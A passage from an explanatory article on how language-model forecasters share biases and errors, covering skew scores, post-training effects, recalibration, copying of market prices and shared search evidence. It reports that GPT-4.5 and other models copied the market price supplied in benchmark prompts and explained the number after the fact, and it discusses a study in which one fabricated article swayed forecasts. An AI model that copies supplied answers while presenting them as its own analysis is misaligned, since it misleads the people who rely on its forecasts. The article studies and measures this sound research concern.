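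Weighted by the number of questions, the errors in the table average about +12 points for the models and +5 for the crowd. Both were scored against the same outcomes, so a shortage of yes answers cannot by itself explain the difference of 6 or 7 points. But the crowd could follow the news, and regular Metaculus users have seen how rarely the dramatic events in its questions happen, experience the models may have lacked.

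Spiro also found that events to which the models gave about 50 percent happened less often than that. This doesn't show that the models lean towards yes, because hedging would produce the same result on a set with few yes answers. Higher forecasts would help distinguish the two, because events given 80 percent should happen more than 80 percent of the time if a model hedges and less than 80 percent of the time if it leans towards yes.

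A better test is to ask the opposite question as well, because the chances that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100 percent, however rare the event is. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, ForecastBench questions and their opposites. Based on the average squared error, the sum of the two answers typically differed from 100 percent by about 22 percentage points.

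Random variation between runs explains only part of the error. If it were the only cause, averaging ten runs should reduce the squared error by about 90 percent. Across all the groups of answers that should have added up to 100, the squared error fell by only 42 percent, so roughly half of the inconsistency seems to recur in every run. Because the errors are squared, they don't show whether the totals were too high or too low.

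### What OptimismBench measures

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use the same idea but keep the plus or minus sign. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student about to take an exam, and asked each model separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The score, which they call skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives the student a 62 percent chance of passing and a 50 percent chance of not passing, the second answer implies a 50 percent chance of passing. The skew is 62 − 50 = +12 percentage points.

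Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had skews of −5.1 and −7.7. Cho and Koshiyama call the models with positive skews optimistic and the two Anthropic models pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the skew was zero, so the inconsistency arises only when a model has to estimate the probability.

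This test needs no outcomes, because a 62 percent chance of passing and a 50 percent chance of failing can't both be right. But it doesn't show where the error is. If the student's real chance of passing is 50 percent, the model overrated success. If it is 62 percent, the model overrated failure, and if it is 56 percent, both answers were 6 points too high. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a model that gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5. Setting both forecasts to 45 percent improves them if the right figures are 50 and 40, but if the right figures are 40 and 30, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

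The formula also has a weakness that matters for the word "optimistic". It can be rearranged as

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

and swapping success and failure leaves the result unchanged. A thorough optimist who gives the student a 75 percent chance of passing and a 25 percent chance of failing, when the right figures are 60 and 40, has a skew of zero. A model that adds 6 points to whatever the question names has a skew of +12. The score therefore measures something closer to saying yes too often than to favouring good outcomes.

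The breakdown by question supports this reading. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini put the chance of success at 57 percent and the chance of failure at 56 percent, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflating both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put them at 43 and 49 percent. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Claude underrates success and is nearly accurate about failure, but the scenarios have no right answers, so nobody can tell which figure is off. Averaging each model's stated chance of success with the chance implied by its failure answer gives 51 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 47 percent for Claude. The models therefore differ by about 4 points in outlook, compared with 21 points in skew.

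Models also lean in different directions in tests outside forecasting. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the wording of classification questions about legal texts and found that models tended to answer no in English, whereas people in surveys tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

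### What training changes

Companies turn a base model into a chat model through additional training, called post-training. Comparing the two models shows what post-training does to a bias. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven such pairs on the same 60 scenarios.

| Family | Pairs | Change in skew from base to chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama (Meta) | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
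| Gemma (Google) | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

Each pair has the same architecture and initial training, so post-training is the most likely cause of the change. It moved all five Qwen models down and all four Llama models up. The result for Mistral is much less certain, because only 11 percent of its base model's answers were in a usable form. For the two larger Llama base models, the share was about 60 percent.

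A downward shift is not always an improvement. The largest Qwen model in the test went from +16.1 to −0.1, but the smallest went from −12.4 to −21.4. The family alone doesn't determine the final sign either, since two bigger Qwen chat models in the main test have skews of about +10. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, but haven't tested, that Alibaba rewarded truthfulness more during post-training while Meta rewarded helpfulness.

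*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) examines preference optimization, a part of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The researchers used the open Tulu 3 models from the research institute AllenAI, which are available in versions from before and after this step. They ran each version several times on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and measured how often the runs were wrong on the same questions.

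After preference optimization, the correlation between the runs' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A further training step, which rewards answers that a program can check, raised the correlation by only 0.03 for the smaller model, an increase within the margin of error.

These correlations are between repeated runs of one model, so they show that the model became more consistent with itself. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, has a similar effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 with little change in accuracy. Errors from models in four different families correlated at 0.40, but the study reports no figure for the same models before preference optimization, so it can't show that this training makes different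 companies' models more alike.

The TruthfulQA result may also not carry over to forecasting. TruthfulQA has fixed, public answers, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that its focus on misconceptions may raise the correlations. If the result does carry over, averaging ten forecasts from one chat model would remove less error than averaging ten from its predecessor, because the ten would vary less. This would not establish whether they all lean towards yes.

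### What opposite signs mean for a panel

Two of the 16 models have negative skews, so an upward lean is common but not universal, and how much of it remains in a panel's average depends on which models are included. GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 come from five companies in three countries, and their average skew is +11. If the excess is split evenly between the two questions, each of their forecasts is almost 6 points too high. By the formula given earlier, detecting this from outcomes would take about 400 independent questions. A panel of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini Pro 3.1 and the two Claude models averages only +3.

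Two models can share mistakes even when their average errors have opposite signs. Suppose both models' forecasts are 20 points too high for wars and 20 points too low for elections, and one model then adds 10 points to every forecast while the other subtracts 10. Their average errors now have opposite signs, but their errors are as correlated as before. In OptimismBench, differences between models account for 35 percent of the variation in skew, and differences between scenarios account for another 24 percent. Some scenarios therefore produce high skews in most models, whatever direction those models usually skew.

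A model's bias may also change direction from one task to another. The Claude Sonnet model in Spiro's study overestimated yes by 7 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a negative skew. The two studies used different model versions and different questions, and either difference could explain the reversal. In a small pilot by Cho and Koshiyama, all seven models rated opportunities as more significant than risks, but when asked how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting, six leaned towards caution.

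### Whether recalibration removes the bias

If a model's forecasts run too high or too low in a regular way, someone can correct them afterwards. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the log odds of a forecast:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

The number b corrects a lean towards yes or no. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a forecast of 50 percent becomes 38 percent, and 80 percent becomes 71 percent. The number a corrects hedging if it is above 1 and overconfidence if it is below 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 78 percent.

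Researchers can estimate both numbers from resolved questions, but b then also reflects how often those questions resolved to yes. A correction learned on Metaculus may make forecasts too low on a set with more yes answers. The correction also can't remove a preference for good outcomes, because it lowers forecasts of both recessions and recoveries. Removing that preference would require labeling each question by whether yes is good or bad news and estimating a separate b for each kind.

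The evidence on whether Platt scaling helps is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that models hedge towards 50 percent, probably because of training on human feedback, and treats Platt scaling as essential. Yuan and colleagues found that a fixed version made GPT-5.1's Brier score 1.7 percent worse. One possible reason for the difference is that the AIA system combines forecasts from several AI agents, and combined forecasts are often too close to 50 percent, while GPT-5.1 answered alone.

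Platt scaling also made GPT-5.1's forecasts less consistent. If a model gives 60 percent both to an event and to its opposite, setting a to 1.5 raises each forecast to 65 percent, so their total rises from 120 to 130 percent.

Instructions don't do much to correct shared biases. Schoenegger and colleagues found that warnings against overconfidence or anchoring made no difference to accuracy. Prompts about historical frequencies improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.014, but the study tested 37 prompts, so the improvement could be chance. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this, but the positive skew remained. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for more than one estimate doesn't consistently reduce bias either, based on experiments on anchoring, the status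 quo and other biases.

Yuan and colleagues had more success with a second model that reads the forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and then revises the forecasts. They trained it on earlier ForecastBench questions and tested it on 1,587 later ones. It improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent and reduced the squared inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite by 89 percent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent, and adjusting the forecasts just until they were consistent improved it by 2.8 percent. Most of the gain therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, and little of it can come from learning how often ForecastBench questions resolve to yes.

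Platt scaling with a positive slope (a > 0) never changes the order of a model's forecasts. If five models all assign a higher probability to a coup in one country than in another, but the second country is at greater risk, their rankings will still be wrong after recalibration. Recalibrating each model can also remove differences between their individual biases, which makes their forecasts agree more closely without adding any information about either country.

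## Experiments with market prices and crowd forecasts

Models can also agree because they have all seen the same number. Suppose a betting market puts a Democratic Senate majority at 75 percent on 1 October, and each of the five models in the invented example has access to that price. Their forecasts range from 73 to 77 percent, and all five include the explanation that the Democrats lead in the polls but the race is still open. That explanation would fit almost any forecast between 60 and 85 percent, so a model can take its number from the market and add the reasons afterwards. If all five do this over many questions, they will score about as well as the market, even if none of them has analysed any polls.

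### How a price reaches a model

The most direct way for a crowd forecast to reach a model is through the prompt. Some ForecastBench entrants receive the crowd's forecast with each market question. This number is called the freeze value because it dates from the "freeze date", the day the program generated the question, which the Forecasting Research Institute says is typically ten days before forecasts are due. The institute provides the freeze value to models in its Tournament ranking, which also allows search and other tools, but not to those in its Baseline ranking, which compares language models without any aids.

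A model that can search may find a question's market price. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, so that they could later test different models on the same material. They filtered out every result that showed the question's own market price, which removed 6.5 percent of all results. Each service returned about 40 pages at a time for each question, so without the filter a model would see the price two or three times per forecast.

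News articles also quote market odds, which makes it hard to hide the price from a model. The investment firm Bridgewater, which built AIA Forecaster, blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets during its tests, but articles on other sites that quote Polymarket could still get through. For questions about past events, a model's training data may also contain the old prices. Paleka and colleagues point out that comparing such a model with the market is circular, because the model can repeat the market's forecast.

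### What copying looks like

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the Tournament ranking on market questions, although several newer models had entered since its release in February. The Forecasting Research Institute investigated and found that multiple models, including GPT-4.5, were copying the freeze value, which is the market price supplied with the question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

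Two models that both follow the price this closely must also agree closely with each other. If each correlates with the price at 0.994, the correlation between them is at least 2 × 0.994² − 1, or about 0.976.

Copying also makes progress harder to see. On market questions, the best Tournament models improved by 0.015 Brier points a year, compared with 0.036 for the Baseline models, which had to produce their own forecasts.

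These figures are a year old, but more recent models have also done well with little more than the price. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reproduces the Tournament ranking of 20 April 2026. On market questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier Index of 75.6 with the crowd's forecast but no search or other tools, while the leading AI entry, Cassi's, had 75.8 with search and tools. A model can therefore get near the top without reading any news, although the scores aren't evidence that Cassi's research was useless, because the two entries answered different questions.

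Copying a freeze value isn't the best way to use it, because the market has usually had ten days to move. This delay can help expose copying. If the price has risen from 40 to 60 percent since the freeze date and five models all answer 40, they probably took the number from the prompt. If they all answer 60, they may have looked up the new price or read the news that moved it.

### Withholding the price

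A more direct test is to ask every question twice, in separate sessions, once with the price and once without it. Suppose two models forecast 35 and 60 percent without the price, but 38 and 48 percent when both see a price of 40 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 10, so much of their agreement came from the price. This test doesn't need outcomes, but for the sessions without the price, the researcher has to remove it from search results and articles as well as from the prompt. Each model should also answer more than once under both conditions, because its forecasts vary somewhat between runs.

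The published comparisons mostly measure accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* reports one on 76 ForecastBench market questions:

| Information available to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither price nor search | 0.116 |
| Price | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 |
| Price and search | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, so a model that had the price but couldn't search would have done better to copy it exactly. The same was true of the best overall AI system in the original ForecastBench results, which scored 0.109 on these questions with the price in its prompt. AIA Forecaster with search beat the market price even when it wasn't given the price, but there were only 76 questions, and an article that quoted the odds may have helped it.

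Giving the model the market price closed about 42 percent of the gap between forecasting with and without search. A price can therefore make it harder to see how little research a model has done, and models with good and bad search tools will look more alike once they all have the price.

Models will still agree somewhat when they can't see the market price. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of Polymarket questions, with no price and no search. On the later questions, the squared errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.62 on average. Four of the six were Claude models, and three of those may have seen some of the outcomes in training. The correlation also includes the luck that all forecasts of an event share. Still, the result shows why the test needs a comparison without the price. If the correlation were 0.62 both with and without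 the price, it would be little evidence that the price made the models agree.

Models can even move towards the market price without being given it. In August 2025, Bridgewater's researchers ran their system on 1,750 questions from markets that were still open, without giving it the prices. Its forecasts typically differed from the price by 30 points without search and by 23 with search. Some of the narrowing may be due to search results that quoted the odds, but forecasters who read the same news as the traders should end up closer to them anyway.

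Tao and colleagues compared individual forecasts by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with the market price hidden and with it shown. When Gemini saw the price, it kept about half of its original disagreement with the market. It rarely copied the price outright, and where it had clearly disagreed before, it almost always stayed on the same side of the price. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's. The version with the price also let Gemini trade and showed it its own bets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the price.

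### Changing the price

A researcher can test whether the market price affects the models' forecasts by withholding it, and can measure how strongly the forecasts follow it by showing the models a false price. Nobody seems to have published an experiment with false prices on forecasting questions, so the numbers here are invented and continue the example of the two models.

| Price shown | First model | Second model | Mean forecast | Gap |
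|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 60% | 47.5% | 25 points |
| 40% (real) | 38% | 48% | 43% | 10 points |
| 60% (false) | 50% | 60% | 55% | 10 points |

The displayed price rises by 20 points and the mean forecast rises by 12, so the mean forecast moves 12/20 = 0.6 times as much as the price. This ratio would be 0 for a model that ignores the price and 1 for a model that copies it.

The same fraction explains the agreement. Each model's answer here is 0.6 times the price plus 0.4 times its own earlier forecast, so the difference between the two models shrinks to 40 percent of its original size, from 25 points to 10, whether the price is real or false.

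Only the price can differ between versions of a question. Each version needs a fresh session, or the model may detect the change. The model must also have no way to look up the real price. Raising the price on a random half of the questions and lowering it on the rest keeps a general lean towards yes from distorting the result. The altered prices should be believable, since a model given a 5 percent chance for a sure winner may rightly ignore the number.

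A further version could show the same number labelled as something irrelevant, such as the page number of a report. A sensible forecaster would take a market price into account but ignore a page number. If forecasts follow the number under both labels, the models are anchoring in the strict sense, and their use of the price is not just a judgement that markets tend to be right.

The experiment can be small because it compares two answers to the same question and doesn't depend on how the questions resolve. If the effect of a 20-point shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, 25 questions are enough to estimate the fraction to within about 0.2.

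### Weighing the forecast against the price

Once the outcomes are known, a regression can show whether the forecasts contained anything the price did not. It estimates the numbers a, b and c in the equation

Outcome = a + b × price + c × forecast

If c, the forecast's weight, is zero, someone who already knew the price would have gained nothing from the forecast. A simpler version drops the constant a and makes the two weights add up to one. In the earlier example, where the crowd's forecast is 60 percent and the models' is 80 percent, the models' weight is zero if 60 percent of the events happen, 0.5 if 70 percent happen and 1 if 80 percent happen.

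*AIA Forecaster* uses the simpler version on 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from a busy prediction market, with forecasts on five dates for each. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but combining its forecasts with the market price improved the score to 0.106. The system's weight in the combination was 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.12 to 0.47.

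On the 76 ForecastBench questions the result was reversed. The system received a weight of 0.87, and adding the price to its forecasts didn't help, so the paper concludes that the price contributed nothing further. But the system's score in this regression, 0.075, matches that of the version with both price and search. If these were the same forecasts, they already included the price, which would explain why adding it again had no effect.

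Tao and colleagues found no benefit from combining. Over all forecast dates, the average of their four models scored 0.224, the market 0.199, and an equal mix of the two 0.205. A mix with 80 percent weight on the market scored 0.200. They didn't run a regression, but these scores are enough to estimate the weight it would have given. Squared error follows the rule for averages from the earlier discussion of diverse models, so

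0.205 = (0.224 + 0.199)/2 − D/4

where D is the average squared difference between the models' forecast and the price. This gives D = 0.026, which means the two typically differed by about 16 points. The weight that minimizes the Brier score is then

Models' weight = 1/2 − (0.224 − 0.199)/(2 × 0.026) ≈ 0.02

So the four models' average deserved almost no weight next to the price. The same formula applied to AIA Forecaster's published scores gives 0.33, as expected. The two results don't really conflict. ForecastGym had only 144 settled questions, so by a rough calculation the 95 percent interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.4 to 0.5, which includes 0.33. Also, almost three quarters of ForecastGym's questions were about sports and culture, whereas Bridgewater left sports out and let its system decide what to search for.

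A weight above zero can also arise without any new information. Suppose market prices are too extreme, so that events priced at 90 percent happen only 82 percent of the time, and a model moves every price halfway towards 50 percent, turning 90 percent into 70. The best mix is 60 percent price and 40 percent model, since 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82, so the model gets a weight of 0.4 even though its forecast is based only on the price. The full equation avoids this error because it can adjust the price directly, with b = 0.8 and a = 0.1. An outdated price causes a similar problem. If the regression uses a freeze value from ten days earlier, a model with access to later news gets weight for that alone.

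The regression is a weak test of models that nearly copy the market price, because they adjust it so little. If a forecast typically stays within one percentage point of the price and outcomes are as uncertain as in the 322-question set, reliably detecting the forecast's contribution would take about 8,600 independent questions, even if every small adjustment were fully justified.

Later prices offer a faster check, since the market should move towards a forecast that reflects information not yet in the price. Tao and colleagues simulated buying the side favoured by a model's forecast whenever the forecast differed from the market price by more than 5 points, then selling at the next recorded price, usually two days later. The trades lost money for all four models, between 11 and 14 cents per dollar. Fees and trading costs explain part of the loss, but prices also tended to move away from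 the models' forecasts.

### Looking for the price in the reasoning

The easiest test is to search the reasoning traces for terms such as "Polymarket", "odds", "implied probability" and "crowd forecast". If a trace starts from the market's 75 percent and adjusts it by two points, the forecast fairly clearly came from the market, but a passing mention shows only that the model had access to the price.

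If a model doesn't mention the market price, that is even weaker evidence about whether the price influenced its forecast. The model may have read that the Democrats were "strong favourites", a phrase that a journalist took from the betting odds. It may also use the price but explain its answer with the polls, because explanations of election forecasts usually cite polls.

The experiment with a false price can expose such cases. If the mean forecast rises from 43 to 55 percent while the traces cite the same polls both times, the polls can't explain the rise. Researchers can also search the documents each model received, since a price in those files could have influenced the forecast whether or not the trace mentions it.

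### When following the price is right

A forecaster who ignores an informative market price is making a mistake. On one ForecastGym question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units. The market price implied a 99 percent chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Traders evidently had information that was missing from the articles, and a model could have got it from the price.

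Improving on the market price is hard, even for strong systems with access to it. Murphy put the price into his system's prompt as a starting point and tested the system on 200 ForecastBench market questions. It reached a Brier Index of 83.8, compared with 81.5 for the price alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014) reports similar evidence about people. The forecasts participants entered in the market were closer to its current state than their initial best estimates had been. The study argues that the market's influence should not count as a bias, because it didn't make the forecasts less accurate and may have made them more accurate.

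Whether models follow the price too closely therefore depends on how much weight it deserves. In Bridgewater's 322-question set, the price deserved about two thirds of the weight, so a system that adjusted its forecast by 0.6 of a price change would be using it about right. In ForecastGym, the price seems to have deserved nearly all the weight, so Gemini, which moved only halfway, probably relied on it too little. But markets can also be slow to react. In another ForecastGym question, which depended on review scores passing a threshold, scores above the threshold appeared online and the models' forecasts rose sharply, while the market stayed below 50 percent. The answer was yes, so a model that copied the price would have favored the wrong outcome.

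Paleka and colleagues suggest that ambitious benchmarks should measure how much a system improves on the crowd. Researchers could then give every model the past market data, because a model would get no credit for repeating it.

Forecasts that follow a market price do not independently confirm it. If five models forecast 75 percent because the market price is 75 percent, the best estimate is still about 75 percent. Someone who treated the forecasts as five separate analyses could arrive at 99.6 percent, using the earlier calculation for separate evidence. The safest procedure is to record each model's forecast before and after it is given the price. The first set shows whether the models agree without the price, and the second is likely to be more accurate.

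Keeping the market price out of the prompt makes it an independent check only if the price doesn't already depend on the models being tested. It is unclear how much of the trading on prediction markets AI systems already do. If their share becomes large, the price will partly reflect the forecasts of the same models it is used to check.

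## Experiments with evidence: agreement from the same sources

Models that never see a market price can still base their forecasts on a single source. In the invented example, all five models mention a Democratic lead in the polls. Maybe each looked at a dozen surveys. Or maybe one pollster released a survey on 29 September, a news agency wrote it up, forty newspapers printed the agency's story, and each model read a different newspaper.

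### From a question to a set of articles

A model that can search the web does not always do so. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same 1,000 everyday prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. If none of the models on a panel searches, their agreement can only come from their training and the wording of the question.

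Next, the model turns the question into search queries. In conversations that users donated to the same study, nearly 80 percent of prompts had more than 20 words, but almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Shortening a question removes details that might have led two models to different pages. For example, five differently worded thoughts about independents, turnout and polling errors can all become the query "Senate forecast October 2026".

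Some forecasting systems even run one search for all their agents. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, criticise earlier systems for often relying on this centralized search. In their own system, a planner gives two to four searchers different angles to research, such as historical frequencies or reasons the favourite might lose. But every searcher also receives the planner's understanding of the question, so if the planner misunderstands it, the mistake reaches all of them.

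The search engine then chooses and ranks the pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compares the pages that AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, cited for the same prompts on one day in June 2026. In 85 percent of 73 comparisons between two engines, they cited none of the same web addresses, and in 60 percent they cited none of the same websites. In Tao and colleagues' ForecastGym, four search services received the same initial queries, and four in five of the addresses appeared in only one service's results.

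Two models will therefore rarely read the same pages if they use different search engines, but they easily could if they share an engine and send similar queries. Amani and colleagues also found that each platform's engine favours certain websites and that the models tend to cite popular pages.

Finally, the model selects the evidence it will use, sometimes after another model has summarised the pages. In ForecastGym, 92 to 95 percent of the items the models cited first appeared in the latest search, so one new story can displace a lot of older material. A shared summary is even riskier, because the whole panel misses whatever it omits. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a document collection, search tool or intermediate text may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages suggest.

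### When many articles repeat one report

Articles at different web addresses can contain the same information, as the forty newspapers show. But articles based on one source aren't always copies. For example, a second reporter may have phoned the pollster and caught an error.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much such repetition should count as evidence. In their artificial problems, each report is right 65 percent of the time, and reports from the same source tend to be right or wrong together. The table shows the case where three reports from one source agree and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

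| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

The formula for the effective number of forecasters gives similar values for the middle rows, 1.9 and 1.4.

An obvious remedy is to tell models to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tried this with four models. When the reports had separate errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems and so discarded good evidence. Their estimates went from almost exactly the right probability to typically 21 percentage points off. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction helped when the reports were copies but did harm when the errors were separate. The models also had information on how strongly the reports depended on one another, which newspapers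 don't provide with their articles.

A single article is sometimes enough to produce agreement. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested how eight forecasting systems respond to one false news article. In the systems that search once, about three quarters or more of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article switched sides after the model read it. Two of the eight were leading systems rebuilt from their published descriptions. One combines ten separate forecasts and the other combines eight. These two search so widely that at least one of their agents found the article in about 90 percent of runs. Averaging the forecasts weakened the article's influence but didn't remove it.

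The systems' average accuracy barely changed. The article improved forecasts when it happened to point towards the eventual outcome and worsened them when it didn't, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore not show that the forecasts now followed one article.

### Giving each agent different articles

If shared articles cause shared errors, agents with different articles should make more independent errors. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, expressed this as a formula and tested it. Their system gives some of the articles on a question to every agent and divides the rest among them. The shared fraction is called the public share, ρ. With 30 articles, three agents and a public share of one half, all three agents read the same 15 articles, and each reads 5 more that the others don't see.

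The proposition assumes that an agent's error has a public and a private part:

Error = ρ × (error from public articles) + (1 − ρ) × (error from private articles)

It also assumes that the private errors are unrelated to one another and to the public error, and that they are equally large for all agents. The correlation between two agents' errors is then

Correlation = ρ²V / (ρ²V + (1 − ρ)²W)

where V is the variance of the public error and W that of the private errors. If V and W are equal, the correlation is 1 when all articles are public, 0.5 when half are, and about 0.16 when 30 percent are.

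The algebra is correct, but it uses ρ for both the share of articles that are public and the weight of the public error. The system makes the most relevant articles public, so an agent may rely on them for far more than half of its forecast. If the public error has a weight of 0.8, the correlation is 0.94. The private errors may also be related, since three copies of one model can misread three different articles in the same way. And the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome keeps the errors correlated even if the agents share no articles.

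In the main test, three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 375 resolved questions from Polymarket. In most versions of the test, the copies then read one another's forecasts and reasons and answered again.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Half the articles public | 0.178 |
| 30 percent public | 0.191 |
| All public | 0.193 |
| Half public, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Half public, agents exchange forecasts but no reasons | 0.211 |
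| One model without any articles | 0.201 |

Separate articles improved the score from 0.193 to 0.178, an advantage over sharing everything that could be chance. Three runs of the half-public version averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 was a good run. There is better evidence that discussing reasons helps, because the three runs without any discussion averaged 0.208.

Some of the articles also revealed the answer. In the paper's worked example, about whether investors would commit more than 1.8 billion dollars to a sale of crypto tokens, one agent cites a Polymarket page showing that the question had resolved to no. After the discussion, an agent lowered its forecast from 86 percent to 11 percent. The articles came from the search service Tavily. In ForecastGym, which shares two authors with this paper, Tavily's date filter let through results that nearly stated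 the outcome for 60 percent of the questions checked. So the discussion may have helped partly because an agent that had found the answer could share it.

In one of the failures the paper describes, three agents forecast whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November. Each agent had its own news reports about the Israeli strikes of 13 June 2025. All three gave a probability of 98 percent, which rose to more than 99 percent after discussion, but the question resolved to no. Li and colleagues blame the evidence, because separate articles about one event are not separate information. Yet the reports were true, and the paper suggests that the agents had misunderstood the question's rules. In that case the model may have caused the error, and a panel of three identical models can't show which explanation is right.

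### Telling the model from the source

Separating the two causes requires varying both the model and the evidence. Schneider and Schramm (2025) did this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. Each question came with three short summaries of background information. In one condition every model received all three, and in the other each received a different one. The models then read one another's forecasts and reasons and revised their own.

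The table shows the groups' log loss before and after this review. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.693.

| | All summaries for everyone | One summary each |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 0.501 → 0.481 | 0.475 → 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | 0.525 → 0.545 | 0.517 → 0.525 |

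Reviewing one another's work helped different models but not identical ones. Only the change from 0.501 to 0.481 was statistically significant. When each model had one summary, an improvement had to be more than twice as large as the one observed for the study to detect it reliably. But when every model had all the summaries, the contrast between different and identical models was 0.04, about 2.5 times its standard error by a rough calculation, so it is probably not noise.

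The experiment shows much less about evidence, because the summaries were of little use. Before the review, models given all three summaries did not forecast significantly better than models given none. Gemini had also written every summary from Metaculus comments, so even the "different" information had passed through a single model.

ForecastGym varies the evidence more realistically, because its saved search results let researchers switch the search service as well as the model. Tao and colleagues repeated the searches every two days while the questions were open. This produced 614 evidence states, each containing everything found on one question at one time.

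With Tavily's results, the four main models had final Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, a range of 0.027. When Gemini 3.8 Flash used the results from each service in turn, its scores ran from 0.212 to 0.255, a range of 0.043. The paper concludes that the choice of source can matter more than the choice of model. But each range depends on one outlier. Without Claude Sonnet 5, the range across models falls to 0.003, and without Serper, which passes on Google's results, the range across services falls to 0.006.

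Systems can also reach similar scores with different evidence. Selvam and Ghosh, in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), tested three search services on 100 hard factual questions. The services led to 25, 25 and 26 correct answers, although their first searches found support for the right answer on 24, 12 and 9 percent of the questions. A study of agreement therefore has to compare the forecasts themselves.

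In this invented example, two models each research 50 questions, and a researcher saves the documents each one reads. Each model then forecasts every question twice from its own documents and twice from the other model's, using a fresh session each time. The researcher measures the typical gap between forecasts as the square root of the average squared difference.

| Typical gap | Same evidence | Different evidence |
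|---|---|---|
| Same model | 4 points | 20 points |
| Different models | 6 points | 20.5 points |

The 4-point gap is noise between repeated runs. Squared gaps from unrelated causes add up, so the noise accounts for 16, the change of model for 36 − 16 = 20, and the change of evidence for 400 − 16 = 384. These sum to 420, which corresponds to a gap of 20.5 points. These two models agree to within 6 points mainly because they have the same documents. With 50 questions, the standard error of a 20-point gap is about 2 points. The comparison can be made without knowing the outcomes.

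Other results would point elsewhere:

- If the 6 and the 20 changed places, each model would give nearly the same forecast whatever it read. Agreement between copies of one model would then reflect the model, and new documents would do little to test it.
- If all four gaps were between 4 and 6 points, neither the choice of model nor the choice of documents would explain the agreement. This is what a true signal looks like, since different models can find it in different documents.
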